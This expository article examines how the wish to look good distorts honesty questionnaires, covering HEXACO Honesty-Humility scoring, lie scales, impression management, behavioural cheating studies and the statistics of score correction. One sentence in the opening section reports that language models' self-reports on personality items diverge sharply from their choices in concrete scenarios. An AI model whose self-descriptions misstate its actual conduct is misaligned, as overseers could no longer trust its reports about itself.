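# Social desirability and strategic answering in questionnaires about honesty and morality

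## How a questionnaire measures honesty and how the wish to look good enters the score

A personality questionnaire is a set of short statements or questions, called items, that people answer about themselves. Psychologists combine the answers into a number, which they treat as a measure of a trait, a lasting tendency in how a person thinks, feels and behaves. The general name for this method is self-report. It costs little, can reach hundreds of people in one sitting, and remains by far the most common way to assess personality, according to Paulhus and Vazire in *The Self-Report Method*.

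Honesty is awkward to measure with a questionnaire. A shy person may well answer questions about shyness accurately, but a dishonest person answering questions about honesty often has a motive to lie and, almost by definition, fewer scruples about doing so. Psychologists call it desirable responding when people give answers that make them look better than accurate answers would. Employers still buy integrity tests for job applicants despite this problem. Researchers have also begun to give personality items to language models, the programs behind chatbots. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found an average gap of 22.7 percentage points between the models' self-reports and their choices in concrete scenarios.

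### From items to a score

One measure of honesty is the Honesty-Humility scale, which belongs to HEXACO, a model of personality with six broad traits. The model is named after the traits' initials: Honesty-Humility, Emotionality, eXtraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Openness to Experience. It came from studies of language in which researchers collected the adjectives people use to describe one another, had volunteers rate themselves or their acquaintances on them, and looked for groups of adjectives whose ratings were correlated. Early work in English found five groups, the "Big Five". Studies of larger sets of words from many languages found six, and the additional group included honesty.

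In *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*, Lee and Ashton describe people who score high on Honesty-Humility as avoiding manipulating others for gain, feeling little temptation to break rules, caring little for luxury and claiming no special status. The trait has four parts. Sincerity means not flattering people or pretending to like them to get favours. Fairness means avoiding fraud and corruption. The other two parts, Greed Avoidance and Modesty, go beyond the everyday meaning of honesty, so a scrupulous bookkeeper who loves expensive watches will lose points.

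*The HEXACO–60* (Ashton and Lee, 2009) presents a short version of the HEXACO questionnaire, with ten Honesty-Humility items. None is a plain statement about telling lies. Respondents mark each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For example, someone might give a 4 to "I would never accept a bribe, even if it were very large", a 3 to "Having a lot of money is not especially important to me", and a 2 to "If I want something from someone, I will laugh at that person's worst jokes". Agreeing with the statement about jokes counts against honesty, so the scorer reverses that answer by subtracting it from 6, and the 2 becomes a 4. The average of 4, 3 and 4 is 3.67. The full score is the average of all ten answers, six of them reversed.

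A score of 3.67 is hard to interpret without knowing how other people score. Among the 936 students at two Canadian universities whom Ashton and Lee studied, women averaged 3.30 and men 3.04. Whether that gap of 0.26 is large depends on the spread of the scores, usually measured by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. Here it was about 0.68. Dividing 0.26 by 0.68 gives a standardised difference, written *d*, of 0.38. Groups that far apart still overlap heavily. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman will score higher than a randomly chosen man about 61 times in 100.

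A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (one falls along a straight line as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (both rise along a straight line). Ashton and Lee asked 462 students to describe themselves and a close acquaintance of each student to describe that student on the same traits. The two Honesty-Humility scores correlated at 0.54. Roughly, if a student's own score is one standard deviation above average, the best guess is that the acquaintance's score for that student is about half a standard deviation above average.

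The agreement of 0.54 with a friend is evidence of validity, the degree to which a score measures what its makers say it measures. There is no perfect measure of honesty to check a questionnaire against, so Paulhus and Vazire describe validation as cumulative. Researchers compare the score with other questionnaires, with the judgements of people who know the respondent, and with behaviour. Agreement with a friend may be weaker evidence than it first appears, because a friend's opinion rests partly on what the respondent has told them, and someone who gives a false impression in a questionnaire may give friends the same impression. The students also had nothing to gain or lose from the result. Comparing scores with what people do when they can cheat for money is a harder test.

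### Where distortion enters an answer

Survey researchers commonly divide answering a question into four steps. The respondent understands the item, recalls relevant information, forms a judgement from it, and reports an answer. The item about the bribe shows how each step can go wrong.

The respondent first has to decide what a bribe is. Someone who counts cash in an envelope as a bribe, but not a weekend away paid for by a supplier, can sincerely choose "strongly agree". The respondent then searches their memory, which is little help because few people have ever had the chance to refuse a very large bribe. They may instead remember returning extra change, which probably comes to mind more easily than padding an expenses claim. Paulhus and Vazire suggest that people with too much information about themselves to sort through may fall back on a "press release" version of their personality.

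Judgement requires a standard of comparison. Paulhus and Vazire note that people normally rate themselves against others in their own culture. A similar habit within a workplace would let an official in a corrupt office feel upright because he takes less than his colleagues. All of this can happen without the respondent noticing. At the reporting step, however, a respondent may knowingly misreport, privately concluding "I'd probably take it if it were large enough" but marking a 5.

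Survey research provides a good deal of evidence on this last step, because researchers can check the answers on some topics. Early American election studies found that respondents overstated voter turnout by 10 to 15 percentage points, as Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) report, and in one meta-analysis (a pooling of earlier studies) between 30 and 70% of people with clinically confirmed drug use under-reported it. The review *Sensitive questions in surveys* concludes that such misreporting is common and depends largely on whether the person has anything embarrassing to report and how the survey is set up. Respondents edit their answers to avoid embarrassment. There is no record against which to check a person's claim that they would refuse a bribe.

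Blair and colleagues also object to the usual name for the problem, "social desirability bias", because it leaves open who desires the answer and why the respondent should care. This matters for honesty questionnaires because a respondent may have a reason to impress a recruiter, for example, but not a close friend or an anonymous researcher.

### Desirable items, answers and people

Desirability can be a property of an item, an answer or a person, and much confusion in the field comes from failing to distinguish the three.

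In 1953, the psychologist Allen Edwards had one group of college students rate how desirable a set of traits was and a second group say which of the traits described them. The more desirable a trait was, the more often the second group claimed it, and the correlation was very high (Wikipedia, *Social-desirability bias*). *The conceptual link between social desirability and cultural normativity* (Bou Malham and Saucier, 2016) gives correlations between 0.86 and 0.90 for later work. These correlations are across items, not people, so they show that one can predict fairly well how many respondents will agree with a statement from how good it sounds. This could be because people claim virtues they lack, or because most people are in fact reasonably kind and reliable and the traits a culture prizes are common in it.

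"Strongly agree" is the desirable answer to the item about the bribe, but it is also the accurate answer for a person who really would refuse. It counts as desirable responding only when an accurate answer would have been less flattering. Bou Malham and Saucier imagine an interviewer who asks "Are you a dishonest person?" and hears "Of course not." The respondent may be honest, may be faking, or may mean something closer to "I know dishonesty is bad and I try to avoid it", which describes standards more than conduct. The interviewer can safely infer little more than that the respondent understood the question.

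Edwards had built a scale to measure desirable responding, using items from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire for detecting mental disorder. High scorers denied, for example, that they slept badly or worried a lot about misfortune. In *A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology*, Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe (1960) pointed out that most college students do not have such symptoms, so a student who denies them may be telling the truth.

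To fix this, they looked for behaviour that the culture approves of but hardly anyone manages. They wrote 50 items, had ten judges mark the desirable answer to each, dropped the items on which the judges disagreed too much, and kept the 33 that best separated high from low scorers among 76 students. A respondent earns a point by agreeing with "I have never intensely disliked anyone", or by denying that they like to gossip. Psychologists call such a set of items a lie scale or a social desirability scale. The 120 students who took both this scale and Edwards's gave the desirable answer to about 14 of the 33 items on average, so it is normal to make a fair number of improbable claims. Their scores on the two scales correlated only 0.35, which is low for scales with the same stated purpose.

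Crowne and Marlowe thought that people who answered to look good did so habitually rather than occasionally. When 31 students took the scale again a month later, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.89. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1983), Crowne explained the habit as a need for approval and reported that high scorers in later experiments were more conforming, more cautious and easier to persuade. But the scores may also be stable because some people really do gossip less than others. Researchers disagree about whether such scales detect lying at all.

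Desirable responding can also be temporary. Paulhus and Vazire give the example of an applicant who badly wants a particular job and exaggerates on that one test. They call a short-lived tendency a response set, and one that persists across time and questionnaires a response style. An employer has to worry about both, because an applicant who is usually candid may still exaggerate on a hiring test.

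### Fooling others and fooling oneself

A flattering answer need not be a lie. In *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* (1984), Paulhus analysed the commonly used desirability scales with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding scores that tend to rise and fall together. The scales fell into two main groups. One reflected impression management, in which respondents knowingly give inaccurate answers to look good to an audience. The other reflected self-deception, usually in the form of self-deceptive enhancement, an overly favourable self-description that the respondent believes.

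If impression management and self-deception are distinct, an audience should affect impression management more. The third study in *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* compared anonymous answers with public ones. Scores on the scales most closely tied to impression management rose most in public. The paper recommends that researchers control for impression management but not for self-deception.

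Promising anonymity isn't enough to make answers about morality trustworthy, because people who sincerely overrate their own morality will do so in an anonymous survey too. Paulhus and John's *Egoistic and moralistic biases in self-perception* (1998) found that some people hold a "superhero" view of themselves, overrating their intellect, dominance and fearlessness, while others hold a "saint-like" view, overrating their dutifulness and restraint. Paulhus Lab's *Socially Desirable Responding* describes the scheme that followed, which distinguishes four styles by awareness (deceiving oneself or managing an impression) and content (competence and power, or morality and getting along).

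In practice, sincere self-deception is hard to distinguish from deliberate self-presentation. Bou Malham and Saucier cite experiments in which people told to appear self-confident raised their scores on a scale of self-deceptive enhancement, so a high score on that scale does not prove that the respondent was sincere. Paulhus and Vazire also describe how a self-presentation that someone repeats often enough can become part of their honest self-image.

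Two other habits distort answers without making anyone look good. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read (acquiescence), and others answer carelessly, at random or in a pattern down the page. The reversed items correct for much of this. A respondent who strongly agrees with all ten Honesty-Humility items gets a 5 on four of them and a 1 on the six reversed ones, for an average of 2.6, below the student mean. Someone who marks 3 all the way down gets exactly 3. To score 5.0, a respondent must strongly agree with the four regular items and strongly disagree with the six reversed ones, which takes attention. Researchers can catch careless respondents with a few items that almost nobody can truthfully affirm, such as having had a recent liver transplant, but a person who is faking well will pass that check easily.

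### What distortion does to the score

A simple model keeps these influences apart:

score = trait + distortion + error

The trait term is the score that accurate answers would give. Error covers slips, moods and misread words, which push the score up about as often as down and tend to cancel as the number of items grows. Distortion does not cancel, because ten flattering answers still average out to a flattering score. Those answers also agree with one another, so the scale can look consistent because of the distortion. According to the course text *Social Desirability Bias*, desirable responding can shift the average, change the correlations between scales and alter a scale's apparent internal structure.

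How much harm this distortion does depends on whether everyone distorts their answers by the same amount. To illustrate, we can inflate the scores of five invented respondents by an average of 0.6 points in two different ways, leaving out error.

| Respondent | Accurate score | Everyone adds 0.6 | Unequal additions | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4.2 | 4.8 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Ben | 3.8 | 4.4 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
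| Chloe | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| Dev | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Eva | 2.6 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 4.5 |

When everyone adds 0.6, the ranking stays the same and the inflated scores correlate perfectly with the accurate ones, so an employer who hires the top scorer still gets Ana. But with a fixed pass mark of 3.5, four people pass, when only two would pass on their accurate scores. When the additions are unequal, the group average is still 4.0, but Eva, the least honest of the five, comes first, and the correlation between accurate and reported scores drops to about 0.1. According to Paulhus and Vazire, survey researchers, who want to know how common something is, worry about an overall bias even if everyone shares it, while personality researchers worry mainly about differences between respondents in how much they distort.

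The model suits honesty poorly because the trait and the distortion are unlikely to be independent. Disorganised people have no obvious reason to exaggerate more than tidy ones, but people low in Sincerity, by Lee and Ashton's description, will put on a show to get what they want. If less honest people distort their answers more, the scores bunch together. In the extreme case, each respondent exaggerates just enough to score 5.0, and their scores no longer distinguish them.

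Ashton and Lee's results are far from that extreme. In their second sample, only 0.7% of 734 adults in Oregon had the top Honesty-Humility score. However, these were research volunteers who had nothing to gain from a perfect score.

### How much one favourable answer is worth

A favourable answer is still some evidence of honesty as long as honest people give it more often than dishonest people do. The strength of that evidence depends only on those two rates.

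Suppose that 90% of honest people and 75% of dishonest people say they would never take a bribe, and that an interviewer starts out 70% confident that a candidate is honest. Of 1,000 such candidates, 700 are honest, and 630 of them give the favourable answer. The other 300 are dishonest, and 225 of them give it too. Of the 855 who give it, 630 are honest, so the answer should raise the interviewer's confidence only from 70% to about 74%.

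The strength of the evidence is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the ratio of the two rates, 90 to 75, or 1.2. If the ratio were 1, the answer would provide no evidence, because both groups would give it equally often. Multiplying the initial odds by the ratio gives the updated odds. Here the initial odds are 70 to 30, or about 2.33 to 1, and multiplying by 1.2 gives 2.8 to 1, which is the same 74%.

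In the same example, an admission is rarer than the favourable answer and more informative. Of the 1,000 people, 70 of the 700 who are honest (10%) and 75 of the 300 who are dishonest (25%) decline to give the favourable answer. The interviewer's confidence that a candidate is honest should therefore fall from 70% to about 48% after an admission. This drop is a reason to take confessions of temptation seriously, even on a test where most people look virtuous.

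However, an admission can count in a candidate's favour if honest people own up to small faults and dishonest people hide them. Paulhus and Vazire describe research in which high scorers on integrity tests assumed that an employer would hire people who admit no past misbehaviour, while low scorers assumed that the employer would take an admission as a sign of honesty.

Ten favourable answers can be no better evidence than one, because a candidate who has decided to look honest will make that decision once and apply it to all ten items. If each answer carried a ratio of 1.2 and the answers were independent, together they would raise the interviewer's confidence from 70% to nearly 94%. In the worst case, the other nine answers add nothing to the first, and the confidence stays at 74%.

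### The sceptical argument

The case against honesty questionnaires has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Dishonest people have a reason to look honest.
2. They are willing to misreport.
3. They can tell which answers look honest.
4. So their scores match those of honest people.

The argument holds only if all three premises are true. *The interdependence of determinants for the strength and direction of social desirability*, a study of bias in surveys of racial attitudes, sets out similar conditions: a strong wish for approval, a lack of privacy and clear beliefs about which answer is desirable. Bias occurs only when all three are present. If this also holds for questions about honesty, a researcher who removes any one of them should get much less biased answers.

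How much reason respondents have to look honest depends on what they gain or lose by the score. They have a clear reason in a job application and little in an anonymous student survey. The premise that people low in Honesty-Humility are willing to misreport is the hardest to deny, given what a low level of the trait means, but it doesn't cover people who deceive themselves and don't realize they are misreporting. Bou Malham and Saucier stress that people also cannot fake the right answer unless they know it. Most probably know it for an item about bribery, but the low scorers who expected credit for their admissions seem to have misjudged their audience. An integrity test may work partly because some dishonest people guess wrong about which answers look good.

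Bou Malham and Saucier summarise a comparison of job applicants, who had much to gain, with anonymous college students, who had little. The scores differed most on scales of virtue and moralism. From this and related findings they conclude that one should not take people's reports of their own moral character as literally true. The difference in scores fits the sceptic's view, but it is a difference in averages. It would appear whether the applicants all raised their scores by a similar amount or behaved like Eva.

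Even if all three premises are true, the sceptic's conclusion follows only if dishonest people distort their answers enough to close the gap in scores, and honest people don't reopen it by improving their own answers. It is easier to defend the weaker conclusion that the scores of honest and dishonest people overlap so much that an employer can learn little about any one applicant from a good score. In the bribery example, the sceptic's conclusion requires a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, while the weaker one is already true at 1.2.

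## Do lie scales detect liars or honest people?

Hardly anyone can truthfully say that they have never taken advantage of another person. The designers of lie scales reasoned that a respondent who claims many such virtues must be misreporting, and will probably misreport on the rest of the questionnaire too. Psychologists call this the "style" interpretation, because it explains a high score by how someone answers questions. The rival "substance" interpretation is that a high score reflects what the person is like, so people who claim to break few rules mostly do break few.

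Whether high scores on a lie scale are taken as a sign of lying or of honesty can reverse a study's conclusion. In 2017, Feldman and colleagues asked 276 online workers about their swearing and gave them a lie scale with questions such as "Do you always practice what you preach?" People who reported swearing more scored lower on the scale. Feldman's team took a low score to mean honesty and concluded that people who swear are more honest, which made news. De Vries, Hilbig and colleagues (2018), in *Honest People Tend to Use Less—Not More—Profanity*, replied that high scores on lie scales go with more honesty, at least among people who have nothing to gain, so the data suggested that people who swear are less honest. In a second reply, *Still Misinterpreting Lie Scales* (2018), they added that the original argument undermines itself, because the high scorers claimed to swear little, and if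 they are liars, they presumably swear a lot.

### How improbable the claims are

The argument that nobody is flawless works best against people with perfect scores, who are very rare. De Vries and colleagues found none among 1,106 people in one study and three among 307 in another. Nearly all the differences researchers analyse are between lower scores. On Crowne and Marlowe's 33-item scale, a student who gives 18 desirable answers has also admitted 15 failings. She may be exaggerating more than a student who gives 12, or she may gossip less.

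The argument also depends on respondents taking "never" literally. One common lie scale includes the item "I never swear", and about 17% of the 1,106 people agreed with it to some degree on a seven-point scale. Based on the spread of answers, de Vries and colleagues suspect that many people were really reporting whether they swear relatively rarely. Someone who swears twice a year and marks a 6 has given a false answer only if "never" is read strictly. Holtrop, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Do Social Desirability Scales Measure Dishonesty?*, studied such items by having people think aloud.

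### The case for substance

McCrae and Costa (1983), in *Social desirability scales*, defended the substance interpretation with a test that many others have since repeated. They had 215 adults aged 27 to 89 rate themselves on traits related to neuroticism (a tendency to feel distress), extraversion and openness to experience, and compared the answers with ratings by their spouses. If lie scales measure exaggeration, adjusting the self-ratings for lie-scale scores should bring them closer to the spouses' ratings. McCrae and Costa tried this with two lie scales, one of them Crowne and Marlowe's, and agreement fell in most cases. For neuroticism, the correlation dropped from 0.58 to 0.49, according to a later critique, *Social Desirability in Spouse Ratings* (Vésteinsdóttir, Steingrimsdottir and colleagues, 2019).

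McCrae and Costa concluded that the scales reflect real personality, so that high scorers are calmer than other people and the adjustment removes some of that difference. But they did not examine honesty, so a lie scale could measure calmness well and still give no information about who cheats.

*Rethinking Social Desirability Scales* (Uziel, 2010) proposed that impression management scales measure self-control, especially around other people. *Impression management ("Lie") scales are associated with interpersonally oriented self-control, not other-deception* (Uziel, 2014) reported four small studies in which high scorers on such scales described themselves relatively humbly, and people who knew them confirmed their self-control. High scorers on self-deceptive enhancement had a grand view of themselves that their acquaintances did not share. These findings are hard to reconcile with the theory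 behind the impression management scale, which was meant to catch deliberate lies.

Perinelli (2026), in *Substantive individual differences in social desirability*, followed 2,648 members of a Dutch survey panel through six yearly questionnaires. Their ranking on a ten-item social desirability scale stayed highly stable, which Perinelli takes as support for a real trait. But a habit of flattering oneself could be just as stable. Perinelli also found that individual changes in the score were related to job satisfaction, but this was self-reported too, so the same habit could affect both.

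### What friends and spouses can confirm

*Rethinking Trait Conceptions of Social Desirability Scales* (de Vries, Zettler and Hilbig, 2014) is the largest study to link a lie scale with honesty through other people's ratings. In it, 1,106 students completed the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR), Paulhus's questionnaire with separate scores for impression management and self-deceptive enhancement. A friend, relative or partner answered the same questions about each student. Students' own impression management scores correlated at 0.45 with the scores others gave them. If high scorers were mostly lying about themselves, people who knew them well should have rated them lower.

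Students and acquaintances also filled in a HEXACO questionnaire. De Vries and colleagues give the resulting correlations between impression management and Honesty-Humility:

| Who rated impression management | Who rated Honesty-Humility | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Student | 0.56 |
| Acquaintance | Acquaintance | 0.62 |
| Student | Acquaintance | 0.32 |
| Acquaintance | Student | 0.32 |

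The lower two rows are the better evidence because one person's answering habits alone cannot produce them. Students who claim never to gossip tend to have friends who describe them as sincere and fair. The correlation falls from about 0.6 to 0.32 when the ratings come from different people, which suggests that answering habits contribute to the correlations in the upper rows. Some of the drop may also occur because friends lack some of the information that students have about themselves.

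Defenders of lie scales reply that friends and spouses are biased too. Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues asked one partner in each of 70 couples to describe their own personality and the other to describe that same person. Both partners also completed Crowne and Marlowe's scale about themselves. Raters who claimed more improbable virtues for themselves also described their partners more favourably. Their lie-scale scores correlated at 0.33 with their ratings of the partner's conscientiousness and at −0.27 with their ratings of the partner's neuroticism. Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues argue that a rater's score cannot contain information about somebody else's personality, so it must reflect a tendency to describe people favourably. If both partners have that tendency, it accounts for part of their agreement, and an adjustment that removes some of it will lower the agreement even when the adjustment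 works as intended.

This is a fair objection to McCrae and Costa, and to some extent to the study of 1,106 students. But it depends on the assumption that partners do not resemble each other. If conscientious people tend to live with conscientious people, a rater's truthful lie-scale answers will correlate with a truthful description of the partner. Seventy couples are also too few to estimate these correlations precisely. More generally, every source so far is somebody's opinion, so researchers have turned to behaviour.

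### What people do when they can cheat or share

*Dishonest responding or true virtue?* (Zettler, Hilbig and colleagues, 2015) compared impression management scores with behaviour in a cheating task. Each participant tossed a coin twice, unobserved, and received €5 for reporting two successes. Honest participants would report two successes 25% of the time, so any excess over 25% in a group comes from cheating, even though nobody can tell which individuals cheated. People with low impression management scores cheated more, the opposite of what one would expect under the style interpretation.

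The sample was only 139 people, and the task is noisy because some of those who say "yes" really did succeed twice. De Vries and colleagues later reanalysed the data for the single item "I never swear". Those who agreed with it claimed the prize at about the rate expected from honest answers, and those who disagreed claimed it more often, but the correlation was just −0.09. For a sample this size, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.25 to 0.08. The result is good evidence that people who claim not to swear don't cheat much more than others, but much weaker evidence that they cheat less.

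Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2021), in *Are social desirability scales desirable?*, pooled 41 samples with 8,980 participants who had taken a social desirability scale and played one or more economic games. In the dictator game, for example, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to another. Giving costs the player money and is socially approved, so it can be used to check claims such as "I never hesitate to help someone in case of emergency". Lanz and colleagues expected scale scores to correlate negatively with prosocial behavior in the games if the scales measure exaggeration, and positively if they measure virtue. The correlation was 0.04. It was 0.07 where the money was hypothetical and 0.02 where it was real, and none of the main scales did noticeably better than the others. Results varied widely between samples. Two samples with fewer than 60 people produced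 correlations above 0.4, while one with 95 people produced −0.20, so no single small study should be relied on.

One of the 41 samples, from a 2019 study by Müller and Moshagen, is especially informative because the same participants, about 460 people, took several tests. They played the dictator game for imaginary money and for real money, and they also had a chance to cheat. According to Lanz and colleagues, impression management scores were related to the gap between what people gave in the hypothetical game and in the paid one, which looks like exaggeration. Yet high scorers also cheated less. Müller and Moshagen also examined an overclaiming questionnaire, another supposed sign of exaggeration, which asks people how familiar they are with a list of things, some of which do not exist. They reported that claiming to know the invented ones did not capture self-serving distortion, and they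 suggested that such claims may come from automatic mental processes that have little to do with trying to look good.

*Filling in the missing pieces* (Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck, 2025) is the largest behavioural study of lie scales and cheating. It tested 1,916 people with two paid measures of dishonesty and found no relation between cheating and scores on impression management or lie scales. Hilbig and colleagues had registered this prediction before analysing the data. They took the two measurements about five weeks apart, and using both averages out some of the luck in a single one. Honesty-Humility was the strongest and most consistent predictor of cheating in the same data, so a failure of the cheating measures does not explain the result for lie scales. *Who lies?* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018) had examined the link between Honesty-Humility and cheating across 16 earlier studies.

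### Why the behavioural results differ

The two smaller cheating studies found that high scorers on impression management were more honest, and the largest one found no difference. Sample size is probably part of the explanation. A correlation estimated from 139 people can easily be off by 0.17, while one estimated from 1,916 people can easily be off by about 0.045. The largest study therefore deserves more weight, and if high scorers do cheat less, the difference is probably small.

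The meta-analysis has limited relevance to honesty because its games measure generosity. A scrupulous person can keep all the money in a dictator game without breaking a rule or telling a lie. The correlation of 0.04 is therefore compatible with high scorers cheating less than other people or just as often.

The prediction that exaggeration should produce a negative correlation between scale scores and generosity also assumes that selfish people exaggerate more than generous people. If both exaggerate equally often, the correlation will be zero. Lanz and colleagues describe high scorers, on the style interpretation, as people who overstate their generosity whatever its actual level, which doesn't imply that selfish people exaggerate more. A correlation near zero is therefore compatible with a scale that measures only exaggeration, as well as with the mixture of style and substance that Lanz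 and colleagues favour.

Lie-scale scores can easily show no correlation with cheating if the high scorers include both honest people and exaggerators. In a hypothetical sample, 20% of low scorers cheat when they get the chance. Of 100 high scorers, 60 describe their virtues truthfully and 6 of them cheat, while the other 40 exaggerate and 14 of them cheat. The high scorers therefore also cheat at a rate of 20%. Müller and Moshagen's results fit this account best, since they found signs of both exaggeration and honesty in the same scale.

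The behavioural studies fairly firmly rule out using a lie scale to detect liars. In anonymous research, none of these studies found that high scorers cheat more. Reports from friends and relatives give decent support to the claim that high scorers are more honest, but the behavioural evidence for it is mixed.

### What a correction removes

Researchers have tried to correct questionnaire scores statistically for "faking good" since at least the 1940s, as Crowne and Marlowe noted. They use a lie scale to estimate how much each person exaggerates, then subtract that amount from the trait score. The three invented respondents below show the risk. The example assumes that the general population averages 3.0 on the lie scale, and the correction subtracts every point above that from the honesty score.

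| Respondent | Accurate honesty | Exaggeration | Honesty score | Lie-scale score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faye | 4.2 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Gus | 3.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Hana | 2.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

The correction is right for Hana, who exaggerated by one point and loses one point. Faye also loses a point, although she exaggerated nothing. Her lie-scale score is high because she really does avoid gossip and return extra change. After the correction, she looks no more honest than Gus. Faye and Hana have the same lie-scale score, so any correction based only on that score will change their honesty scores by the same amount.

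In practice, researchers usually remove the part of the trait score that the lie scale can predict. Three correlations determine whether this helps. Call the correlation between a person's own honesty score and a friend's rating of their honesty *a*, the correlation between the honesty score and the lie scale *b*, and the correlation between the lie scale and the friend's rating *c*. After the correction, the person's score will correlate with the friend's rating at:

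(*a* − *b* × *c*) / √(1 − *b*²)

In Ashton and Lee's student sample, *a* is 0.54, and in the study of 1,106 students, *b* is 0.56 and *c* is 0.32. Because these values come from different samples, the result is only a rough guide, but the correction would lower agreement with friends from 0.54 to about 0.44. If the lie scale measured only exaggeration, unrelated to what friends see, *c* would be zero and the correction would raise agreement to about 0.65, as its inventors hoped. The correction lowers agreement once *c* exceeds about 0.17, so it does harm even if the lie scale picks up only a modest amount of real honesty.

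Correcting honesty scores may be more useful if the aim is to predict cheating. Hilbig and colleagues found lie scales unrelated to cheating, so *c* is zero when cheating replaces the friend's rating. If *b* is still 0.56, the correction would strengthen the relation between the honesty score and cheating by about a fifth, for example from 0.20 to 0.24. The evidence from friends counts against correcting honesty scores, while the largest cheating study, taken at face value, mildly favours it. Settling the question would require measuring all three correlations in the same people, because a value of *c* only slightly above zero would cancel the gain.

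Leising, Locke and colleagues (2016) point out that controlling for a lie scale should bring self-ratings closer to other people's ratings, but that several studies of other traits failed to find this improvement. Connelly and Chang (2016), in *A Meta-Analytic Multitrait Multirater Separation of Substance and Style in Social Desirability Scales*, combined earlier data on self-ratings, other people's ratings and performance to find out why. They found that inflated self-reports obscure the relation between personality and performance, and that lie scales pick up part of this inflation. But scores on these scales depend even more on conscientiousness, emotional stability and agreeableness, so correcting for them removes more of the traits than of the inflation. Lanz and colleagues note that the meta-analysis covered only the BIDR. It also relied on informants, who have their own biases.

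### When a job depends on the answers

Defenders of lie scales reply that nearly all of this evidence comes from volunteers with no reason to lie. An anonymous student's lie-scale score may well reflect how much the student gossips. Job applicants have something to gain, and if some of them exaggerate much more than others, their scores could mostly reflect exaggeration. McCrae and Costa conceded the point about their own volunteers, according to Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues. De Vries and colleagues likewise say their claim that high scorers are honest applies only where little is at stake.

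There is some evidence that the meaning of the score shifts with the stakes. De Vries and colleagues cite a study in which self-ratings and other people's ratings on an impression management scale correlated at 0.40 when little was at stake and at only 0.24 among job applicants. Lönnqvist and colleagues (2007), in *Substance and style in socially desirable responding*, tested two groups of army officer trainees, 57 and 62 people, when they applied for their training and again three years later. The trainees generally scored higher on scales of desirable responding as applicants, when a place depended on the result. A weaker link between the score and real virtue would also make correction less harmful. If *c* in the formula above fell from 0.32 to below 0.17 and the other correlations stayed the same, the correction would begin to help.

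The same two studies also contain evidence against the defenders. The correlation of 0.24 among applicants is still positive, so those who claimed more virtue tended to have acquaintances who agreed. The officer trainees largely kept their rank order over the three years, so many who scored high as applicants also scored high when they were not under pressure. Under pressure, scores seem to reflect both exaggeration and something lasting about the person.

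Researchers disagree about how well lie scales catch people who are deliberately faking. Lanz and colleagues describe one study in which Crowne and Marlowe's scale identified fakers better than the BIDR did, and another in which only the BIDR identified them. Röhner, Thoss and Uziel (2023), in *Can People With Higher Versus Lower Scores on Impression Management or Self-Monitoring*, used machine learning to test whether people with high and low impression management scores differed in how they faked an extraversion test. Among the 260 participants, high and low scorers faked in much the same way, except on one of the two methods when people faked high extraversion scores. This counts against the idea that the scale identifies habitual fakers. The scale could still help detect that someone is faking now, since a lie-scale score may rise under pressure even in a person who normally scores low.

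It is much easier to notice that a group's average has risen than to identify the individuals responsible. If 20 of 100 applicants are faking, and a cut-off on the lie scale flags 60% of them and 20% of the candid applicants, it will flag 12 fakers and 16 candid people, so more than half of those flagged are candid. These 16 are likely to include some of the most upright applicants, because people like Faye score high without exaggerating.

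Applicants who understand the purpose of the scale face a dilemma. Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2022), in *Why it is impossible to give the right response with social desirability scales*, give the example of an applicant responding to "I never cover up my mistakes". Agreeing makes the recruiter suspect a lie, and disagreeing means admitting to covering them up. An honest applicant has no safe answer, while a calculating one can try to guess how many small faults the recruiter would like to see.

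## How respondents reinterpret moral questions

Instead of lying or admitting a fault, respondents can reinterpret an item by reading it in a sense that allows a favourable answer they can regard as true. For example, an applicant who once overslept and blamed a late train might have to respond to "I never cover up my mistakes." If they decide that "covering up" means hiding something serious, they can agree with a clear conscience.

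An applicant who reinterprets a question may remember the events correctly and be wrong only about what the words cover. This differs from lying, because a liar knows that the answer is false. It also differs from ordinary self-deception, where the mistake is about the facts, as when an applicant sincerely but wrongly remembers admitting to having overslept.

Reinterpretation is hard to distinguish from a fair reading of a vague item. One useful test is whether respondents would keep the same reading if it counted against them, or if they were judging someone else. A man who doesn't count his own insincere compliments as lies is reading "lie" fairly if he also excuses his brother's, but not if he calls his brother a liar for them.

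Some cases fall between these categories. An applicant may deliberately choose a convenient meaning while knowing that the recruiter intends another, which misleads the recruiter about as much as a lie would. Other people adopt the convenient meaning without noticing, which is one way they deceive themselves.

### The main forms

"Lie" is probably the easiest word for respondents to interpret narrowly. One questionnaire on everyday lying includes the item "I tell lies in order to spare another's feelings". People who believe that a white lie is not a lie can disagree with it, even if they often tell white lies. "Taking advantage" is also easy to interpret narrowly. Respondents who think it requires a victim who complained can agree with the item "There has never been an occasion when I took advantage of someone else" if nobody has complained. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking about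 different kinds of lie separately, as *The LYin lying tendency scale* (2024) does for altruistic lies, selfish lies and lies that help a person fit in. Someone who doesn't count kind lies will then distort only one part of the result.

Words like "never" and "always" invite a looser reading, as the item "I never swear" did. *Original Elements of Marlowe-Crowne Social Desirability Scale* includes the item "I never hesitate to go out of my way to help someone in trouble". A respondent who must answer "true" or "false" may feel that "false" describes someone who often hesitates, so "true" may seem less misleading.

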